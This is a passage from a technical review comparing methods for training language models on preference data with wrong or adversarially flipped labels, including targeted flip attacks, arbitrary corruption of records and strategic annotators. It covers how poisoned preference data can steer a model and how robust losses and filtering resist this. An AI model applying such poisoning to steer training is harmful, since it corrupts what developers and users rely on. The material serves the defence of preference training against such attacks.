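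The rDPO column shows that a guarantee for random flips is little evidence of robustness to flips chosen by an attacker. With the correct flip rate of 30%, rDPO did best against random flips and worst against the targeted attack. Its correction adds 0.75 to the gradient weight of every pair, in the direction of the pair's label. Random errors cancel on average, but an attacker can choose flips that all push the model the same way.

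WDPO and KLDPO did best under the targeted attack, but their distance from clean DPO was also about 0.09 with no attack. They probably stayed close to the starting model regardless of the labels. KLDPO used τ = 0.05, which by the earlier formula would shrink every margin to about a twentieth of DPO's, although the researchers also capped the weights.

Yang and colleagues then ran targeted attacks on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, with three runs per setting. The distances here compare only the two responses in each test pair, so they are on a different scale from those in the previous table.

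| Method, 30% targeted flips | SHP | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.071 |
| Trim-K | 0.126 | 0.150 | 0.077 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.043 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.039 | 0.071 | 0.030 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the penalty, which any developer could add to ordinary DPO. At a 5% flip rate, however, the penalty made results worse, increasing the distance on SHP from 0.015 to 0.030.

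The guarantee also requires K to be at least the true number of flips, which a developer would rarely know. The researchers chose K by comparing the resulting policies with the clean policy. At a true flip rate of 20%, K = 0 was the best setting for Trim-K without the penalty in eight of nine runs.

In a neural network, the gradient of m changes during training, so the impact scores change too and the proof no longer applies. A network with eight hidden units, trained on the same kind of frozen features, gave a similar pattern. Without the penalty, the distance was 0.213 for DPO and 0.297 for Trim-K; with the penalty, it was 0.141 for DPO and 0.115 for Trim-K. None of these experiments fine-tuned a whole language model.

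### Corrupting whole records

An attacker may be able to alter the responses as well as the labels. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024, presented at AISTATS 2025), Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues allow an attacker to inspect all N records and change up to εN of them in any way. Their theorem covers these arbitrary changes, whereas R3M's theorem limits the size of each outlier term.

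They fit the reward robustly, put a confidence region around it, and choose a policy that does well under the least favourable reward in that region. To fit the reward, the basic version first filters out records with suspicious features. It then alternates between keeping the share 1 − ε of records that the current reward explains best and refitting the reward to them. ROPO's filter works in a similar way, but this method starts from the corruption model and the theorem.

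The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards and the effects of actions are linear in d known features, and that the developer knows ε. It also requires coverage, because an algorithm learning from a fixed dataset cannot try anything new. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which extends the corruption model to several interacting agents, describes coverage as having data on situations that the desired policies would encounter.

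Mandal and colleagues bound the gap in expected reward under each of three coverage conditions. The table shows only how the bounds depend on ε when ε is small, and omits the factors for the number of features, the number of steps and the quality of coverage.

| Coverage condition | Dependence on ε | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: the data vary in every feature direction | ε · e^√ln(1/ε) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
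| Low relative condition number: the data cover the directions that the target policy uses | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio: another measure of how well the data cover the target policy | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Reducing the share of corrupted records improves these bounds, but collecting more data at the same share does not, because none of them depends on the number of records.

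Some error of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose 55% of the labels on a comparison favour A, and an attacker could have changed 10% of them. The original share could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so the labels would not show which response people prefer, however many were collected. Worst-case guarantees are therefore weakest on close comparisons, where a small share of false labels can reverse the majority. Random flips at a known rate below one half don't create this ambiguity, because their average effect is predictable and rDPO can subtract it.

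The bounds are also far from practical. In one example using the third condition, the bound is informative only when fewer than one record in 40,000 is corrupted. Above that rate, it exceeds the largest gap that the reward limits allow. This example assumes a single step, 100 features, a coverage ratio of 1 and the most favourable value of the constant from the Bradley–Terry model, and it ignores any further constant hidden in the notation. The method for the second condition is also very slow. With 100 features and ε = 1%, its formula gives about 10^16 runs of another learning algorithm, compared with around 100 for the third condition's method.

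### Annotators who want to steer the result

Annotators can also corrupt the data deliberately to influence the final model. For example, someone who slightly prefers short answers might always vote for them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., NeurIPS 2025) studies this case. Each of k annotators labels n pairs and may answer as if they had any other reward function, as long as they use it consistently. The aim is to maximise the average of the annotators' true rewards.

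A training method is strategyproof if honest labelling is at least as good for an annotator as any alternative, whatever the other annotators do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. Under one of these methods, a single strategic annotator can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad.

In the worst case, any completely strategyproof method for learning from k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data. The proof treats training as an election with annotators as voters and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By that theorem, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter, which could mean ignoring all the others, or always choose between the same two options.

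To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that rewards are linear in known features and that a policy can set the average of each feature independently, so the achievable combinations form a box. They can then use the pessimistic median:

1. Estimate each annotator's reward weights separately, with a confidence region around them.
2. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of values that the regions allow.
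3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Taking the median of annotators' weights limits how much any one of them can change the result by exaggerating. Suppose five annotators give a feature weights of −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The average is 0.3 and the median is 0.5. If the first annotator claims a weight of −10 instead, the median stays at 0.5, but the average falls to −1.5, and a policy trained on the average would avoid a feature that four of the five want.

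Under the box assumption, annotators cannot give up influence over one feature to gain influence over another. This is reasonable for tone and length if a chatbot can combine them freely, but not for features that depend on each other, such as length and level of detail.

Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because it has to estimate the weights from limited data. An annotator can gain at most an amount of order √(d/n) by misreporting, multiplied by a factor for how well that person's own data cover all policies. Ordinary guarantees need coverage only of the best policy. The shortfall in average reward is of order

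√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

with a coverage factor on the second term and logarithmic factors left out. Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second. If we ignore the coverage factor, making the second term as small as the first takes about k³ labels per annotator, or a million each for 100 people. MultiPref has 227 annotators with about 184 labels each, so the second term would be roughly 250 times the first.

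The median can also disadvantage minorities. If four annotators give a feature a weight of 0.1 and the fifth gives it −1, the average is −0.12, so avoiding the feature would maximise the average reward. But the median is 0.1, so the policy favours the feature. The fifth annotator may be exaggerating or may sincerely care ten times as much as the others, and the median resists manipulation because it treats both cases alike.

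## How the methods compare in experiments

A robust method can only repair the damage that wrong labels do to ordinary training. Im and Li (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) show that this damage can be close to zero when preferences are clear and training is short.

### When ordinary training tolerates flips

Im and Li analyze DPO, IPO and SLiC. In their setup, each prompt belongs to one of two groups with opposite preferred answers, each a single token. The language model represents a prompt as a list of d numbers, its embedding. They assume that each group's embeddings cluster around one direction on a sphere, and γ measures how tight the clusters are. Labels flip at random at rate ε.

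The analysis covers the early part of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. At the start of a DPO run, every pair has the same weight in the gradient, so the direction of training depends on a simple average over the pairs. Flipping labels at random with probability ε shrinks the expected gradient to 1 − 2ε of its clean size but doesn't change its direction, and with enough pairs the errors cancel out.

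The theorem requires at least 25 pairs, at least 64 dimensions and a suitable angle between the two groups. It applies as long as the flip rate stays below

1/2 − C · [(2 + γ) / γ] · √(log N / N),

where N is the number of pairs and C a constant. With probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is then at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))).

The flip rate doesn't appear in this second formula, so the guarantee is equally strong at any flip rate below the threshold. But it depends heavily on the clusters. With d = 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the exponential factor is about e^(−82) at γ = 0.5 but 0.37 at γ = 0.05, where the bound may be too weak to be useful.

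As the flip rate ε approaches one half, the expected error rises roughly linearly towards 50%. For loosely clustered data, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1 / [γ²(1 − 2ε)²], ignoring logarithms. rDPO's guarantee depends on the flip rate in the same way, so rDPO does not avoid this growth.

Im and Li tested the theory on statements about how an AI might behave. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average embeddings of the two groups of statements were 18.3 apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". Averaged over ten runs, accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the first behaviour than on the second under all three losses. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups further and tolerated more flips, while a smaller model separated them less and tolerated fewer.

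These tests measure whether a model ranks one-token answers correctly, which is easier than learning to write good responses. Im and Li recommend a robust loss such as Dr. DPO for poorly separated data, but they did not test any such loss and leave that comparison to future work.

They also suggest that the theorem would hold for flip rates that vary between pairs, with ε as the average rate. This can fail if the flip rate depends on the group. Suppose the two groups' directions are perpendicular, and 60% of labels flip in the first group and none in the second. The average rate is 30%, but early in training the model learns the wrong answer for the whole first group.

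### Different papers, different winners

Most comparisons of robust methods come from researchers who propose one of them. The table shows each method's win rate minus DPO's, in percentage points.

| Source | Model and data | Random flips | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 40% | cDPO −1.1, rDPO −0.3, ROPO's loss +2.9, sigmoid loss +5.2 |
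| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B, Anthropic-HH | 40% | cDPO +0.1, rDPO +0.1, ROPO's loss +1.6, sigmoid loss +2.5 |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Ministral-8B, OASST1 | 40% | rDPO −0.6, Dr. DPO +2.6, Hölder-DPO +5.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic-HH | 40% | rDPO +4.5, Dr. DPO +12.7 |
| Luo and colleagues | 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 20,000 pairs | 30% | cDPO −4.6, rDPO +5.5 |
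| Kim and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, UltraFeedback | 30% | Dr. DPO +2.6, DPO-PRO −2.9 to −1.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, UltraFeedback | 60% | Dr. DPO −1.5, DPO-PRO +1.0 to +2.0 |

Losses with smaller gradients on labels that the model strongly contradicts perform best most consistently at flip rates up to 40%. The sigmoid loss, σ(−m), belongs in this group because Dr. DPO at its default setting has the same optimum. rDPO's results vary much more, from slightly below DPO's to well above them.

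Part of the winners' lead is unrelated to the added label flips. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss was 3.0 points ahead of DPO before Nishimori and colleagues flipped any labels. The flips also left little damage to repair, since flipping 40% of labels lowered DPO's score by only about five points on each dataset. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the RE-PO paper, cites a much larger effect, a 30-point drop from ten points of extra noise. But Gao and colleagues, the source for that figure, saw drops of that size only above 40% noise.

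Training length may explain some of the variation, because more epochs give a network more time to memorise flipped labels. Nishimori and colleagues trained their language models for one epoch, but they trained a small network for 100 epochs on the very different task of picking the larger of two handwritten digits. On the digit task, a 40% flip rate cut accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3% with the logistic loss that DPO uses, and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss.

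PrefCleanBench, from *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), is the broadest comparison by researchers who don't propose a robust loss. They trained Llama-3-8B with eight algorithms on four datasets, without adding flips, and scored the responses with a separate reward model. rDPO scored below DPO on all four datasets, with 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic-HH. Their table of training settings doesn't list a flip rate for rDPO, so the strength of its correction is unclear. The benchmark doesn't include Dr. DPO, ROPO, R3M-DPO or Hölder-DPO.

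The ranking of methods can reverse when labelling errors follow a pattern. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH with labels flipped either at random or in favour of shorter responses. At length-dependent flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO was less accurate than ordinary DPO. One would expect this if flipped labels outnumber correct ones for some kinds of pair. When two-thirds of the labels on a comparison are wrong, DPO moves towards a 67% preference for the worse response, while Dr. DPO at its default setting moves towards 100%. In tests by Yang and colleagues, rDPO ranked first against random flips and last against targeted ones.

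GAPO, a method from Cho and colleagues, did best in their own tests with both random and length-dependent label flips. But on Mistral-7B with 20% random flips, its win rate was barely above Dr. DPO's, at 27.8% against 27.4%. At each step, GAPO shifts the model slightly in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins drop the most. It doesn't treat a low margin as evidence of a wrong label.

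The choice of evaluator can also change how the methods rank. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim and colleagues found that DPO-PRO beat DPO and Dr. DPO at every noise level when reward models scored the responses. When GPT-4o mini judged them, DPO-PRO generally did worse than the others at low noise and beat them only at high noise.

Papers do not use the methods' names consistently. "R-DPO" means rDPO in the Hölder-DPO paper but a correction for response length in the GAPO paper, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* gives cDPO's formula for rDPO. A weak result reported for "rDPO" may therefore come from a different loss.

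### What the tests leave out

Almost all of these experiments flip labels uniformly at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol and says it represents annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Uniform flips represent accidental slips reasonably well, but they ignore both the annotator and the pair being compared, while subjective labels depend on who is judging.

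Researchers also add the flips to data that already contain errors. If 10% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random brings the total error rate to 26%, because some flips correct existing errors. If 25% are wrong, the same flipping brings it to 35%. The "true" flip rate that Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO counted only the flips they had added.

AI judges can also bias the results, because GPT-4 produced the ratings behind UltraFeedback and models from the same family often do the judging. A loss could win by making the model imitate GPT-4's ratings more closely, without handling errors any better. Judges and reward models can disagree sharply. When Yeh and Li cleaned HelpSteer2 and trained with the CPO algorithm, GPT-4o rated the new model at least as good as the original in 70.5% of comparisons, but the new model's average reward fell from 6.92 to 4.31.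 With 200 prompts per comparison, sampling alone gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

Test accuracy has the opposite weakness and can make wrong labels look harmless. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic-HH with between 0% and 50% of labels swapped. The average margin halved when 16% of labels were swapped for a small DeBERTa model and 33% for Gemma-2-2B, but accuracy changed much less. This is consistent with theory, since random flips shrink margins without changing their order. For a true reward difference just under 3, a 16% flip rate should cut the learned difference by about half. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) similarly reports that replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's benchmark score only from 0.843 to 0.804.

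In *Aligning to Illusions*, the reward model also relied more on answer length as the labels became noisier. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped. A judge that scores long answers higher could therefore miss some of the damage.

Many papers don't measure how much results vary between training runs, and some measure only part of this variation. Nishimori and colleagues report averages over ten random seeds, but the seeds affect how a trained model samples its responses, so their significance tests can't show whether a second training run would give the same ranking. In the GAPO paper, the win rate of one baseline, SimPO, had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across three training runs. If other methods vary as much, several gaps in the table above could be due to chance.

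Choosing settings by their final results also exaggerates gains. For two of their filters, Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs and reported the best outcome. In the robot tests, R3M had more settings to tune than its baseline. The language models in the table have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models. A larger model may learn the true preferences faster but also memorise more of the errors.

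### Why one method finds 1.2% and another 25%

Bukharin and colleagues report that R3M-DPO marked 1.2% of the pairs in Anthropic-HH and 10.8% of those in a dataset of summaries as outliers. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of Anthropic-HH is contaminated. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share at 38.97%, or 125,334 out of 321,600. The 321,600 is exactly twice the number of training pairs, so it may count responses instead of pairs. The three figures for Anthropic-HH can all come from the same labels because none of them directly measures how many labels are wrong.

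R3M marks a pair when the model gives its label a probability below 1 − λ. This cut-off was between 15% and 35% in the language experiments. At the start of training, every label has a probability of 50%, so R3M marks nothing even if half the labels are wrong. Suppose 25% of labels are flipped and the model scores the better response 0.5 higher in every pair. The flipped labels then have a probability of 38%, and R3M still marks none of them. If the difference grows to 2, their probability falls to 12% and R3M marks them all.

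Hölder-DPO estimates contamination with a formula rather than a cut-off. The formula gives zero when all labels have the same probability and a positive number otherwise. Suppose the annotators make no mistakes, and the model gives half the labels a probability of 90% and the other half, which are close calls, a probability of 50%. At γ = 2, Hölder-DPO estimates 13% contamination, while R3M marks none of the labels.

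A single model can produce both published numbers. If it gives 52.8% of labels a probability of 95%, 46% a probability of 35%, and the remaining 1.2% a probability of 20%, then R3M with λ = 0.75 marks 1.2% of pairs and the Hölder formula gives 25%. This example is artificial, but the real experiments differed in ways that would widen the gap. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B for one epoch with a mild cap on the pull. Fujisawa and colleagues trained Phi-2 for three epochs with a loss that pushes majorities towards certainty, which spreads the probabilities further apart.

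Having people relabel a sample of pairs would be a better test than using another model. Researchers could sample pairs flagged by both methods, by only one, and by neither. Several people would judge each pair without knowing its original label or group, and could call it a tie or reject both responses. The unflagged sample is essential. If 5% of the labels that Hölder-DPO accepts were wrong, those errors would make up 3.75% of the dataset, about three times the share that R3M flags.

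A vote by new judges would identify unpopular labels more reliably than wrong ones. If two responses are equally good, five new judges would all reject the original label only 3% of the time. But if the label reflects a view that 20% of people sincerely hold, they would all reject it 33% of the time. To distinguish such a label from a mistake, researchers would need to ask the original annotator again, or at least ask the new judges for their reasons.

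### Cleaning, relabelling or collecting more

A developer can also deal with suspicious labels before training and then use ordinary DPO. Fujisawa and colleagues found that DPO on filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. Yeh and Li compared 13 methods of cleaning a dataset. The table gives the average reward of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on data cleaned by some of these methods. A method "disputes" a label if it scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one.

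| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove pairs that most of six reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the labels that most of six reward models dispute | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep 6,000 complex prompts, ignoring labels | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

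Removing pairs by majority vote scored highest on all four datasets. The test may favour this filter somewhat, because Li co-wrote the earlier paper that introduced it and a reward model also did the scoring. Still, the gain was larger than any from rDPO. Even when trained on the filtered data, rDPO scored below DPO trained on the original data on every dataset.

Cleaning the data seems to help largely by removing uninformative pairs, which no corrected loss is designed to detect. If the labels removed by the filter were wrong, reversing them should have worked at least as well as removing them, but on PKU-SafeRLHF reversing them halved the score. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the disputed pairs in HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as greetings and vague questions, for which neither response was much good. On Anthropic-HH, keeping only 6,000 complex prompts, selected without using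 the labels, improved the result even though it discarded about 96% of the data.

Filtering also takes little money or computing time. Yeh and Li estimate that checking all of Anthropic-HH would cost about $350 with GPT-4o, or take less than six hours on four high-end graphics processors with the six reward models. But they warn that automated cleaning can remove minority viewpoints, and their benchmark can't measure how often it does, because nobody knows the correct labels.

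Whether to relabel existing pairs or collect new ones depends on the kind of error. Suppose 20% of labels flip at random and a developer can afford three more labels. If all three go to one pair, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, and the factor (1 − 2ε)² makes that pair worth 0.63 of a clean one. Three new pairs with one label each are worth 1.08 clean pairs in total, so they are the better purchase if prompts and responses cost little to write. New pairs don't help when labelers share a bias, because the new labels will contain it too. Expert labelers or clearer instructions may help, and a developer can send experts only the pairs on which the filters disagree.

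Research on training with automatically checkable answers also suggests that better algorithms may not make up for noisy data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested several improved algorithms with 50% noise. None improved on the standard algorithm by more than 2% on every benchmark, and all did 3.1% to 7.3% worse than the standard algorithm trained on clean data. It also found measurable harm even at 20–30% noise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that most models stayed close to their clean performance with up to 30% of answers wrong, and that some tolerated 70%. The harm varied greatly with the model and the subject, which is another reason to doubt that one ranking of robust methods will hold everywhere.

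### What developers do about wrong labels

There is less evidence about what laboratories do in practice. The reports on Command A and Skywork-Reward-V2, discussed earlier, focus more on training length and careful data curation than on special loss functions. Neither adjusting training length nor curating data requires an estimate of the flip rate.

Robust losses are easy to try because the widely used training library TRL includes rDPO as an option. For a dataset with 15% label noise, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends rDPO with ε = 0.15. It also suggests dropping pairs on which fewer than 70% of annotators agree or whose label conflicts with a reward model's prediction, and relabelling the most uncertain pairs. Effective filtering lowers the flip rate, so a developer who filters first and still sets ε to 0.15 will probably overcorrect.

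Under IPO's squared loss, a label's influence grows without limit as the model disagrees with it more strongly, and IPO did worse than DPO on both language tasks in the R3M experiments. The guide nevertheless recommends IPO when the noise rate is unknown, on the mistaken basis that the squared loss limits the influence of wrong labels. Its advice to relabel uncertain pairs is safer because relabeling adds evidence about the labels instead of another assumption about how they went wrong.
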